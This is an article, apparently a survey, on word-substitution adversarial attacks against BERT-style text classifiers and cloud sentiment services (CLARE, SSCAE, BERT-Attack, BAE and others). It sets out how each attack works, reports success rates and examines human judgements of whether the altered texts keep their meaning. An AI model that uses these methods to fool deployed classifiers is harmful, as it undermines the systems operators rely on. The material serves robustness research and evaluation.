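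In sentiment tasks, both attacks use counter-fitted word vectors to filter out antonyms, which should catch "terrible", but the filter is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues show BERT-Attack changing "rivals the top" to "rivals the bottom" in a review comparing a film to Japanese animations, and Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that antonyms and irrelevant words still get through. The attacks don't filter antonyms in the inference task, and doing so would not stop swaps like "dog" for "cat" anyway.

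### CLARE's three operations

Li, Zhang and colleagues released CLARE in September 2020. It uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and can do three things at each position i of a text x₁ … xₙ:

- Replace hides the word xᵢ and fills the blank, for example changing "fantastic" to "amazing".
- Insert adds a blank after xᵢ, for example changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words behind a single blank, for example changing "New York" to "York". CLARE uses it only on noun phrases, which keeps the results more grammatical.

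Write x̃ for the text with the blank and x̃_z for the text with the word z filled in. A filler has to meet two conditions:

p(z | x̃) > k and sim(x, x̃_z) > ℓ

Here p is the masked model's probability. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reuses the three operations with a different search, and gives CLARE's values as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. A minimum probability works better than a fixed number of candidates when the context is restrictive. If only three words are plausible, BAE still takes 50 candidates, whereas CLARE would take only the three.

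CLARE picks the passing filler that leaves the target model least confident in the correct label. It keeps the best operation at each position, then applies these operations from strongest to weakest until the label changes. BERT-Attack and BAE choose the position before testing what to put there, so they can waste a change on a word with no damaging substitute.

The results below are for news items. GPT-2 supplied the perplexities, and LanguageTool counted the grammar errors.

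| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity (62.8 before the attack) | Grammar errors added per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 |
| TextFooler with GPT-2 filter | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 |
| BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 |
| CLARE without the minimum probability | 95.7% | 6.8% | 162.8 | 0.71 |

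Both attacks based on masked models added far fewer errors than TextFooler, although the true counts are probably higher because LanguageTool misses errors in verb forms. The last row shows that the minimum probability accounts for much of CLARE's readability but somewhat lowers its success rate. Most of CLARE's lead over BERT-Attack comes from having three operations, since a version that could only replace words succeeded 66.7% of the time.

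A fluent insertion can still change a text's meaning. In one inference pair, a woman repeats a magic word "but nothing happened", which CLARE changed to "but nothing unexpected happened". The new sentence no longer means that the spell failed, and the hypothesis was about her frustration at that failure.

*AdvExpander* (2020) inserts whole phrases, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people", and returns the successful attack with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity. When one sentence implies another, it adds the same phrase to both so that the correct label stays the same. It cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.7% to 27.2%.

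### How many of the candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to count the synonyms among BERT's top 30 candidates for each changed word in the same news items. With the word hidden, as in BAE, an average of 0.44 candidates out of 30 were synonyms of the word in any of its senses. With the word visible, as in BERT-Attack, the average was 0.72. Counter-fitted vectors produced more synonyms than either method.

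Antonyms were rarer still, at 0.06 and 0.09 per list, and about 28 of the 30 words were unrelated according to WordNet. The low antonym figures are partly due to the type of text. Attacks on news mostly change nouns, and few nouns have an antonym. In a review, the label often depends on adjectives such as "excellent", most of which have antonyms.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested how much the attacks rely on such candidates. They reran the attacks but required the old and new words to have a counter-fitted cosine similarity of at least 0.5, the same loose limit TextFooler's code uses. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79.4% to 20.7% on news and from 93.5% to 49.5% on restaurant and shop reviews. BAE's rate, measured with a stricter sentence check than in the original paper, fell from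 14.3% to 0.3% on news and from 31.5% to 0.4% on the reviews. The rule may have excluded some acceptable substitutes, but a drop this large suggests that most successes needed words with a clearly different meaning.

### Giving the model more information

Later attacks tried to make the model's suggestions closer in meaning to the words they replace. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) gives the example "I love this movie", where a model may well suggest "hate" if "love" is hidden. Its attack uses BERT's other training task, next-sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether the second of two sentences follows the first. The attack gives BERT the original sentence followed by the same sentence with the blank, so the input still contains the hidden word. It then filters the candidates by counter-fitted similarity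 and sentence similarity.

This attack reduced BERT's accuracy on long film reviews to 9.5% by changing 4.2% of the words, slightly better than BERT-Attack. On inference pairs it was about as strong as TextFooler, but it increased grammatical errors by 1.9% instead of 9.7%. TextFooler changed "a portrait of grace" to "a spitting of grace", while the new attack changed it to "a sketch of beauty". Maheshwary and colleagues did not test the paired input without the counter-fitted filter, so it is unclear which of the two helped more. They also note that some candidates were still not synonyms.

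SemAttack, by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), uses BERT's internal vectors, which differ for each use of a word. It collects up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each common word and stores the vector of every occurrence. When "experienced" is a verb, its neighbours among these vectors include "encountered" and "witnessed", and when it is an adjective they include "skilled" and "trained". This helps avoid the wrong-sense synonyms that a thesaurus produces. With full access to a BERT model that predicts star ratings, SemAttack cut the model's accuracy from 70.6% to 2.4% by changing fewer than 5% of the words.

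Zhang and colleagues instead retrained the model that proposes the words. For each training sentence they made one copy with synonyms or closely related words and one with antonyms, changing about a fifth of the content words. Let h be the vector for the original, h⁺ for the similar copy and h⁻ for the opposite one. For a single sentence, the training minimises

−log [ e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) / (e^(cos(h, h⁺)/τ) + e^(cos(h, h⁻)/τ)) ], with τ = 0.05

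If both copies have a cosine of 0.9 with the original, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the opposite copy's cosine drops to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.002. The training therefore pushes sentences with opposite meanings apart, much as counter-fitting does with antonyms.

To stop errors like "finances", they also trained the model to fill in blanks in the kind of text being classified, such as other film reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. They avoided the classifier's own training data because sentences that resemble it are less likely to mislead the classifier.

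With a limit of 75 queries per text, the attack succeeded against BERT on 65.4% of one-sentence film reviews, compared with 63.4% for TextFooler and 56.4% for BAE. An automatic score for how well meaning was preserved rose from 0.65 with ordinary BERT to 0.79. Training on both goals at once raised that score to 0.85 but lowered the success rate to 60.6%, because the model then produced little except close variants of the original word. Zhang and colleagues instead alternated between the goals, which made the candidates more varied. The candidates for "performances" then included "characters", "effects" and "director", which suit a film review but mean something else. The attack's final version of "the performances are immaculate" was "the script are immaculate", which is ungrammatical and praises a different part of the film.

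## SSCAE, one generator step by step

By 2024, designers of word-swapping attacks could already use parts such as word rankings, masked language models, sentence encoders and fluency checks. Rafiei Asl and colleagues combined these in one generator, SSCAE, short for semantic, syntactic and context-aware. In their view, BERT-Attack and BAE found substitutes that suited the context but sometimes lost the meaning or the grammar. To prevent this, SSCAE recalculates its similarity threshold for every word it replaces. It also tries several swaps at once to strengthen the attack.

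SSCAE needs black-box access to a target model that returns confidence scores. It works in five steps:

1. Hide each word in turn and rank the words by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Use BERT to collect candidate substitutes for the top-ranked words.
3. Drop the candidates that fail a check by a sentence encoder, GPT-2 or a part-of-speech tagger.
4. Try combinations of the remaining candidates on the target model.
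5. If no combination changes the label, start again from the one that came closest.

### Ranking words and collecting candidates

The ranking works as in BERT-Attack and takes one query per word. In the second step, BAE hides the important word and BERT-Attack leaves it visible, and both use BERT's predictions for that position. SSCAE instead runs BERT on the important word's neighbours, two on each side. Rafiei Asl and colleagues explain this only briefly, but each run apparently hides one neighbour and leaves the important word visible. If "friendly" is the important word in "The waiter was friendly and the soup was superb", the four runs hide "waiter", "was", "and" and "the" in turn, and each gives a list of likely words for the position of "friendly". With "waiter" hidden, the list might include words that suit a room, such as "cosy".

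The attack takes the 60 most likely words from each of the four runs and merges the lists, which overlap so much that the result is only a little longer than 60 words. In tests with lists of 10 to 60 words, longer lists made the attack more successful, but after 50 words the gains shrank and similarity fell faster. Widening the window from two neighbours to four clearly helped, but widening it further added little.

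### A separate threshold for each word

SSCAE puts each candidate into the text and scores the result with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE also use. BAE rejects anything that scores below 0.8, but a fixed limit suits some words better than others. One word may have a dozen close substitutes above 0.9, so a limit of 0.8 also lets in much worse ones, while another may have only one candidate above 0.8.

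SSCAE therefore computes what Rafiei Asl and colleagues call a dynamic threshold from the scores of each word's own candidates:

DT = S_N − λ(S_max − S_N)

Here S_max is the highest score, S_N is the Nth highest, and λ controls how far below S_N the threshold lies. Suppose the scores are 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.60, with N = 3 and λ = 1. Then S_N is 0.88, which is 0.07 below the best score, so

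DT = 0.88 − 0.07 = 0.81

The first three candidates survive and the other two drop out.

Rearranging the formula makes the rule easier to understand. A candidate with score S passes if S > DT, which is the same as

S_max − S < (1 + λ)(S_max − S_N)

With λ = 1, a candidate may therefore trail the best one by up to twice as much as the Nth candidate does. In the example the limit is 0.14, so the fourth candidate fails because it trails by 0.21.

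The rule becomes looser when the scores fall quickly. If they are 0.95, 0.84, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.51, the third is 0.23 below the best, so the threshold drops to 0.49 and all five candidates pass. The dynamic threshold is therefore most lenient for words with few good substitutes. Rafiei Asl and colleagues add a lower bound of 0.7, which they chose by trial and error. In this example, it removes the last two candidates.

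In a long text the lower bound hardly matters, because changing one word barely moves the score. The candidates for a word in a 150-word review might score 0.998, 0.997, 0.995 and 0.990. A fixed limit of 0.7 or 0.8 would accept them all, while the dynamic threshold, again with N = 3, is 0.992 and rejects the last. This is an advantage over a fixed limit, but the dynamic threshold only compares candidates with one another, so an antonym passes if the encoder gives it one of the highest scores.

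### The GPT-2 and part-of-speech checks

GPT-2 supplies a second score for each candidate:

S = P_S − P_I

P_S is the probability GPT-2 assigns to the substitute given the words before it, and P_I is the same probability for the original word. Rafiei Asl and colleagues call this measure syntactic correctness, though it measures fluency more than grammar. They also apply a dynamic threshold to it.

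On the published formula, this threshold often removes nothing. The invented probabilities for "The service was ___" give an example. The original word, "excellent", had a probability of 0.10. The candidates "terrible", "slow", "superb" and "eminent" had 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00001, so their scores are 0, −0.06, −0.08 and about −0.10. With N = 3 and λ = 1, the threshold is

DT = −0.08 − 0.08 = −0.16

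No word can fail this test, because even a word with a probability of zero would score −0.10. "Eminent" passes, although GPT-2 assigns it one ten-thousandth of the probability of "excellent". No word can fail whenever the most likely candidate is more than twice as likely as the Nth, which must be common, since language models usually concentrate their probability on a few words. Morris's limit, which compares logarithms of the probabilities, would easily reject "eminent".

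A lower bound could make up for this, though its value is unclear. The pseudocode has separate bounds for the encoder's score and GPT-2's score, while the text gives only one value, 0.7. This is presumably the encoder's bound, which leaves GPT-2's unstated. A bound of 0.7 is reasonable for a cosine, but for the GPT-2 score it would require a substitute to be at least 70 percentage points more likely than the original word, and almost no candidate would pass.

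SSCAE checks parts of speech in more detail than earlier attacks did. It tags each candidate after putting it into the sentence and rejects it if its tag differs from the original word's. If the only difference is between singular and plural, SSCAE instead changes the candidate's form to match. It also rejects a verb with the same root as the original, to avoid counting a change of tense, such as "enjoyed" to "enjoys", as a new word.

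### Trying several swaps at once

TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace one word, keep the most damaging substitute, and move on to the next. This can miss a combination of substitutes that would change the label. Suppose a classifier has two labels and a confidence of 0.95 in the correct one. For the first word, substitute A lowers the confidence to 0.80 and substitute B lowers it to 0.85, so a one-at-a-time search keeps A. Replacing the second word might then lower the confidence to 0.60 with A in place, but to 0.45 with B. Only the combination with B changes the label, and the search has already discarded B.

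SSCAE keeps several substitutes for each word and tests them together, in what Rafiei Asl and colleagues call a local greedy search. They use three words with four substitutes each, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations

Testing every combination of the 60 or so candidates for each of three words would take more than 200,000 queries. To pick the four substitutes, SSCAE tries each surviving candidate on its own and keeps those that most lower the model's confidence in the correct label. If a single swap changes the model's predicted label, the attack stops.

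On long film reviews, changing one word at a time gave a success rate of about 85%, however many substitutes SSCAE kept. Changing two words at a time, with four substitutes for each, gave 91.6%. Short texts probably benefit less from combining changes. SSCAE changed 16.6% of the words in SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words, so a typical success involved only one or two swaps. Most of these attacks probably ended before the search tried combinations.

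If all 64 combinations fail, SSCAE keeps the one that leaves the model least confident in the correct label. It then repeats the process on that text with the next three words in the ranking.

Each combination changes all three words, even if two would have been enough, and SSCAE never restores the unneeded change. It checks substitutes only one at a time, and the pseudocode includes no check on the combined text, so three small losses of meaning can add up. Since the best failed attempt becomes the new input, later rounds may measure similarity against an altered text instead of the original. Rafiei Asl and colleagues criticise TextFooler for this kind of comparison.

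### Results against BERT

Rafiei Asl and colleagues tested SSCAE on BERT classifiers for seven datasets. They drew 1,000 texts at random from each dataset and repeated every test five times with new samples. In the table, the second figure in each pair is for BERT-Attack or BAE, which share a row in the original results. MultiNLI, an inference dataset, covers more kinds of writing than SNLI's image captions, and its "mismatched" part comes from types of text that the classifier did not see in training.

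| Texts | Accuracy before | Attacked accuracy | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews | 95.6% | 1.6% / 5.1% | 4.8% / 4.1% | 112 / 273 | 0.92 / 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 4.2% / 11.4% | 10.8% / 4.4% | 418 / 454 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| SST-2 film sentences | 93.0% | 12.5% / 18.2% | 14.3% / 14.5% | 64 / 92 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| MR film sentences | 85.3% | 15.6% / 19.2% | 17.4% / 15.2% | 54 / 126 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
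| SNLI hypotheses | 89.4% | 11.5% / 21.4% | 16.6% / 18.8% | 26 / 26 | 0.76 / 0.71 |
| MultiNLI premises, matched | 85.1% | 9.2% / 18.9% | 12.3% / 14.5% | 42 / 64 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| MultiNLI premises, mismatched | 82.1% | 9.6% / 20.7% | 13.9% / 15.1% | 35 / 61 | 0.82 / 0.77 |

SSCAE had the lowest attacked accuracy on every set, even compared with three attacks not shown in the table. It did best on Yelp, where the classifier got fewer than 2% of the reviews right and the altered texts had much higher similarity scores than those of the other attacks. The results on IMDB were more mixed, because SSCAE changed 10.8% of the words, more than any other attack, and its similarity score was no better than BERT-Attack's. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so SSCAE replaced about 23, compared with about 9 for BERT-Attack. This may be partly because SSCAE changes words in threes and never restores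 any.

The query counts are hard to reconcile with the method. SSCAE uses one query per word for the ranking, and Yelp reviews average 152 words according to Jin and colleagues, or 133 in a different sample used by Chen and colleagues. The ranking alone should therefore take more than the 112 queries that Rafiei Asl and colleagues report for the whole attack. They may have left the ranking out of the count.

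The figure for IMDB, 418 queries, is also low. Changing 23 words in groups of three takes about eight rounds, and seven failed rounds of 64 combinations each would already use 448 queries. This rough estimate from averages suggests that the filters often left fewer than four substitutes for a word.

SSCAE also runs BERT, GPT-2 and the sentence encoder many times for each text, so queries are only part of the computation. Attacking 1,000 texts took two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds per text.

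### Where the rival figures come from

Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran other attacks with the TextAttack software, but they say they used the best published results for BERT-Attack and BAE. The Yelp and IMDB figures are the ones Li and colleagues reported for BERT-Attack, and the MR figure is the one Garg and Ramakrishnan reported for BAE. Those earlier attacks used different samples of text, and possibly differently trained copies of BERT. The accuracies before the attack also match the earlier papers to the decimal, although new random samples would normally produce slightly different values.

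The SNLI row doesn't fit this description. For the attack by Li and colleagues, it gives an attacked accuracy of 21.4% and a similarity of 0.71, while they originally reported 7.4% and 0.40. For TextFooler, it gives 16.9% and 0.73, while the original figures were 4.0% and 0.45. Both attacked accuracies originally reported were therefore lower than SSCAE's 11.5%. The new figures probably come from runs with a stricter similarity threshold. This would make the comparison with SSCAE fairer, since it is easier to fool a model when the attack is allowed to change the meaning more, but the table would then mix results from different kinds of test.

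The largest discrepancy concerns HardLabel, an attack that uses only the predicted label, without confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes a search that runs in the opposite direction from SSCAE's. It first replaces randomly chosen words with counter-fitted neighbours, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. Then it restores as many original words as it can while keeping the wrong label. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for better substitutes to bring the text as close as possible to the original.

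On IMDB, Maheshwary and colleagues' HardLabel attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1% by changing 3.1% of the words, with a similarity of 0.89. All three results are better than SSCAE's. However, the SSCAE paper reports an attacked accuracy of 10.8% for HardLabel, with 4.6% of words changed and 521 queries. A limit on queries might explain the difference, because HardLabel's genetic algorithm can run for 100 generations of 30 texts. If so, SSCAE's advantage on long film reviews is that it needs fewer queries, and an attacker with plenty of queries might do better with HardLabel. On Yelp, SSCAE still does better, with an attacked accuracy of 1.6% compared with the 5.2% that Maheshwary and colleagues report for HardLabel.

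### Other models and cloud services

SSCAE also worked against four other networks. On Yelp reviews, it cut accuracy from 96.0% to 0.56% for an older recurrent network and from 97.0% to 1.9% for ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. On mismatched MultiNLI pairs, it cut accuracy from 76.2% to 6.1% for ESIM, a network built for the inference task, and from 86.4% to 9.9% for BERT-Large. Standard BERT's accuracy fell to 9.6% on the same texts, so the larger model's size gave it almost no extra protection.

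Rafiei Asl and colleagues also tested SSCAE on commercial sentiment analysis services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used 500 reviews from each of two datasets and compared SSCAE with TextBugger, an attack that can misspell words or split them, for example changing "awful" to "aw ful".

| Service | Reviews | Accuracy before | After TextBugger | After SSCAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | IMDB | 86.2% | 23.3% | 17.6% |
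| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 91.8% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB | 91.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Google Cloud NLP | Yelp | 90.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | Yelp | 85.2% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| IBM Watson | Yelp | 86.5% | 4.6% | 2.8% |

SSCAE's texts had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.91, with 2.6% to 7.5% of the words changed. But SSCAE lowered accuracy only slightly more than TextBugger did, and on IMDB this lead partly disappears with the original TextBugger results. *TextBugger* (2018) reports success rates of 100% against Microsoft's service and 97.1% against IBM's, which would leave them with accuracies of 0% and about 2.6%. The services may have changed between the two studies. Oddly, Rafiei Asl and colleagues also give TextBugger similarity scores of 0.69 to 0.75, although the attack as originally designed rejects texts below 0.8.

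All of these targets are old, and none is a leading model today. BERT dates from 2018, ESIM from 2016 and ALBERT from 2019, and the recurrent network uses a 1990s design. *TextBugger* was already attacking the same three cloud services in 2018. SSCAE's results therefore show how it compares with other attacks on small classifiers, but they can't predict its success against current language models. Chen and colleagues have since included a newer language model, Qwen2.5, in their tests of word-swapping attacks, but SSCAE was not among the attacks they combined.

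### What each part contributes

Rafiei Asl and colleagues compared five ways of setting the threshold. One of them, "Nth score", sets it to S_N, which is the same as setting λ to zero.

| Threshold | Yelp: attacked accuracy | Yelp: similarity | MultiNLI mismatched: attacked accuracy | MultiNLI mismatched: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2% | 0.87 | 11.2% | 0.78 |
| Average score | 3.0% | 0.90 | 12.8% | 0.79 |
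| Median score | 2.8% | 0.90 | 12.6% | 0.81 |
| Nth score | 2.0% | 0.92 | 10.9% | 0.81 |
| Full formula | 1.6% | 0.92 | 9.6% | 0.82 |

The full formula beat the constant threshold on both measures, but its advantage in attack strength on Yelp was only 6 reviews in 1,000. The Nth score alone produced nearly all of the improvement in similarity. Adding the λ term made the attack slightly stronger. Changing λ had little effect, with attacked accuracy on Yelp between 1.6% and 2.1% for values from 0.5 to 10.

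The constant threshold and the value of N are not given with these results. N is also the number of substitutes per word in the search, which is four, so it may be 4 here too. If so, the results for the average and the median are puzzling. The median keeps roughly half of a list of about 60 candidates, far more than a threshold near the fourth-best score normally would. Having more candidates to choose from should make the attack stronger, but here the attack was weaker and changed more words.

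Removing the encoder check lowered attacked accuracy from 1.6% to 1.2% on Yelp and from 11.5% to 7.5% on SNLI. The attack also succeeded with fewer changes, replacing 3.2% of the words on Yelp instead of 4.8%. Similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.73 on Yelp and from 0.76 to 0.60 on SNLI. The check therefore weakens the attack only a little, especially on long texts, where there are many other words to try.

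There is no corresponding test without GPT-2 or the part-of-speech tagger, so the results can't show whether the GPT-2 check helps, which is doubtful given its formula.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues also seem to have chosen their settings on the same sets of texts they used for the final results. This may make SSCAE look slightly better than it would on new kinds of text. Maheshwary and colleagues, by contrast, set aside a tenth of each set for tuning.

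### Scoring with one's own filter

SSCAE chooses its words with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and the similarity scores in the results evidently come from the same encoder, since the paper names no other for this purpose. This makes the scores partly circular. Suppose five altered texts are equally faithful to the original and deserve a score of 0.85, but random errors in the encoder produce 0.78, 0.82, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.93. If a filter keeps the two highest-scoring texts, their average will be 0.91, although they are no more faithful than the rest. The drop from 0.92 to 0.73 when the filter is removed has the same problem, because scores will fall when an attack stops selecting for them.

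The circularity also makes comparisons between attacks unfair. BERT-Attack uses the encoder only to discard finished texts that score too low. SSCAE selects for a high score at every step, so some of its lead on Yelp, 0.92 compared with 0.77, is to be expected.

Rafiei Asl and colleagues ran a test that may indicate how much this matters. They replaced the filter's encoder with Sentence-BERT. Similarity stayed at 0.92 on Yelp and fell by only 0.01 or 0.02 on three other datasets, while accuracy under attack rose, for example from 4.2% to 8.7% on IMDB. The paper leaves unclear which encoder computed the reported similarity scores. If it was still the original encoder, then selecting for its random errors had raised the scores very little, but if Sentence-BERT scored the texts it had filtered, the test doesn't show how much those errors matter.

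Even a separate encoder would miss errors that both encoders make, such as giving a high score to a sentence whose meaning has been reversed. Garg and Ramakrishnan found a similar weakness in their own attack, where the version with higher encoder scores produced texts that people judged less natural. Filtering and scoring with the same encoder remains common. TextFooler and BAE both do it, and in 2026 Chen and colleagues still measured similarity with the module they used as a constraint.

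The risk is greater for SSCAE than for BERT-Attack because SSCAE lacks BERT-Attack's filter for antonyms in sentiment tasks. The examples that Rafiei Asl and colleagues present as successes include a review in which SSCAE changed "Great location!" to "Terrible location!"

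## Whether human readers agree that the meaning is kept

Papers that introduce an attack usually draw a conclusion about the model they attacked. They seldom spell out the argument, which has three premises:

1. The model answered correctly on the original text and gives a different answer on the altered one.
2. The correct answer has not changed.
3. A reader would notice nothing wrong with the altered text.

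They conclude that the model is brittle, meaning that its answers depend on details of wording that make no difference to people.

A program can confirm that the model's answer changed, but only people can confirm that the correct answer stayed the same and that readers don't notice the edit. Studies that asked people found that attacks often fail both tests. The first test matters far more for showing that a model is brittle. If a clumsily worded review is still clearly positive, a model that labels it negative is wrong. But if the edit has made the review negative, the model is right and the example is not evidence of brittleness.

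### SSCAE's sample texts

The samples that Rafiei Asl and colleagues print to illustrate SSCAE vary a great deal in how well they keep the original meaning. One review reads "Great location! Close to shops and theatre. Nice staff." SSCAE replaced "Great" with "Terrible", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The opening now means the opposite and contradicts the next sentence, since being close to shops and a theatre is normally an advantage. A reader could defend either label, so the negative one is hardly an error.

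In another sample, a customer praises a café's coffee, scone and atmosphere and calls it a "Nice place to hang out". SSCAE changed "Nice" to "Fantastic", and BERT's classification switched from positive to negative. The altered review is more favourable than the original, so no reader would call it negative. The brittleness argument describes this kind of failure.

Other samples change the meaning but not the correct label. One customer complains that a business refused to cremate a cat because its owner had never been to the clinic before. SSCAE replaced "clinic" with "hospital", a different sort of place, but the complaint is just as negative and BERT was wrong to label it positive. In the premise of an inference pair, Poirot looks at the narrator "very earnestly", and the hypothesis is that he was disappointed. Replacing "earnestly" with "carefully" changed BERT's answer from neutral to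 implied. The two adverbs differ in meaning, but neither shows whether Poirot was disappointed.

### Whether the correct label survives

Rafiei Asl and colleagues also asked three doctoral students of applied linguistics, who had no part in the research, to label 100 original texts mixed with the altered versions. Most of the students chose the right label for 92.5% of the original Yelp reviews and 86.0% of SSCAE's versions. For inference pairs, the figures were 91.2% and 77.4%. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE scored one to three points lower than SSCAE on both sets. A majority vote on 100 texts can only give whole percentages, so these figures must involve some averaging or a larger sample that they do not describe.

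The students also rated how meaningful each text was, from 1 to 5. SSCAE's Yelp texts averaged 4.0, close to the originals' 4.2. But the students rated each text by itself, so the ratings don't measure whether an altered text means the same as the original. "Terrible location!" is meaningful even if the original praised the location.

The labels are more informative, although readers make mistakes on unaltered texts too. Let a be the readers' accuracy on originals, r their accuracy on altered texts, and k the share of altered texts that keep their correct label. Suppose that the other altered texts have clearly switched to the opposite label, and that readers judge them as accurately as they judge originals. They then choose the old label only by mistake, so

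r = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

With a = 0.925 and r = 0.860, k is 0.92. If the damaged texts are ambiguous, so that readers split evenly, ½ replaces (1 − a) and k falls to 0.85. SSCAE lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp from 95.6% to 1.6%, a drop of 94 points. If the students' texts were typical, about 80 to 87 of those points were real errors by the model, so most of the evidence for brittleness on long reviews holds up.

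Readers agree less often that the meaning is kept when the texts are short. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 adults about more than 3,000 film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Nine attacks had altered some of the reviews to mislead DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. By the same calculation, between 56% and 78% of the altered texts kept their label.

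Participants saw both versions and rated, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), whether the meaning was preserved. Ratings differed widely between attacks. The table gives the results for seven of the attacks.

| Text | Correctly labelled by readers | Suspected of being computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic algorithm (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
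| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Sememe attack | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Readers labelled texts from TextFooler and the genetic algorithm, which take their substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, almost as accurately as the originals. They did little better than chance on texts from BAE and CLARE, which fill in blanks with a masked language model. This is consistent with the tendency of masked models to suggest words that fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. CLARE's high success rate and low perplexity are therefore weak evidence of how many of its examples are valid.

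BAE's 55.4% is far below the 84.8% that the doctoral students achieved on BAE's Yelp reviews. Text length probably explains much of the gap. If an attack reverses one adjective in a 150-word review, a reader can usually still tell the verdict from the rest of the text, but a 20-word review may have only one adjective that matters.

### When people choose the words

Invalid examples might result from a poor algorithm, or word swapping itself might be too restrictive. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people write the attacks. They recruited 43 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. After practising on three easier exercises, the workers altered 170 film reviews to make RoBERTa misclassify them. They could replace words but not add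 or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and the grammar. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the model's prediction and showed its new confidence after every change.

The workers misled RoBERTa on 48.8% of the reviews. They had managed 86% in a practice exercise without the rules on meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the workers' texts and of the texts that four automated attacks had made from the same reviews.

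| Attacker | Success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries per valid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Sememe attack | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The human workers needed very few queries, but 42% of their successes had changed the review's sentiment. The constant feedback may have encouraged this, since making a review less negative is the easiest way to make a model less sure that it is negative. The workers' texts were about as natural as the automated ones. When Mozes and colleagues gave the task to academic researchers with experience of language processing, the success rate was even lower. Even so, the workers produced label-preserving examples for more than a quarter of the reviews, so such examples are not especially rare.

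A review can keep its sentiment label even when a word substitution changes the meaning of a sentence. One negative review complained that famous actors took part in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and RoBERTa's prediction switched to positive. Human raters gave the altered review an average sentiment of 1.0, the most negative score possible, and rated its naturalness 4.0 out of 5. The altered sentence praises the film, but the rest of the review evidently made the negative sentiment clear. The automated attacks may therefore have used many bad synonyms despite their high scores for sentiment.

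### Whether the meaning survives

Scores are much lower in studies where people are asked directly about meaning. Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each one. The workers saw both versions side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both well below the average of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues proposed as the pass mark.

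The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's (38% overall). Some were mistakes people hardly ever make, such as "we wanting" or "can't compares". In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants saw new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

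Hauser and colleagues made the most severe estimate, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve the meaning. They based it on ratings of single word swaps. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 changed words, each within an 11-word stretch of text, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 means "somewhat agree". 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

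An attack counted as valid only if every swap in it was. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is about

p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that swaps one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. Because many attacks change several words, the overall share of valid attacks is only about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

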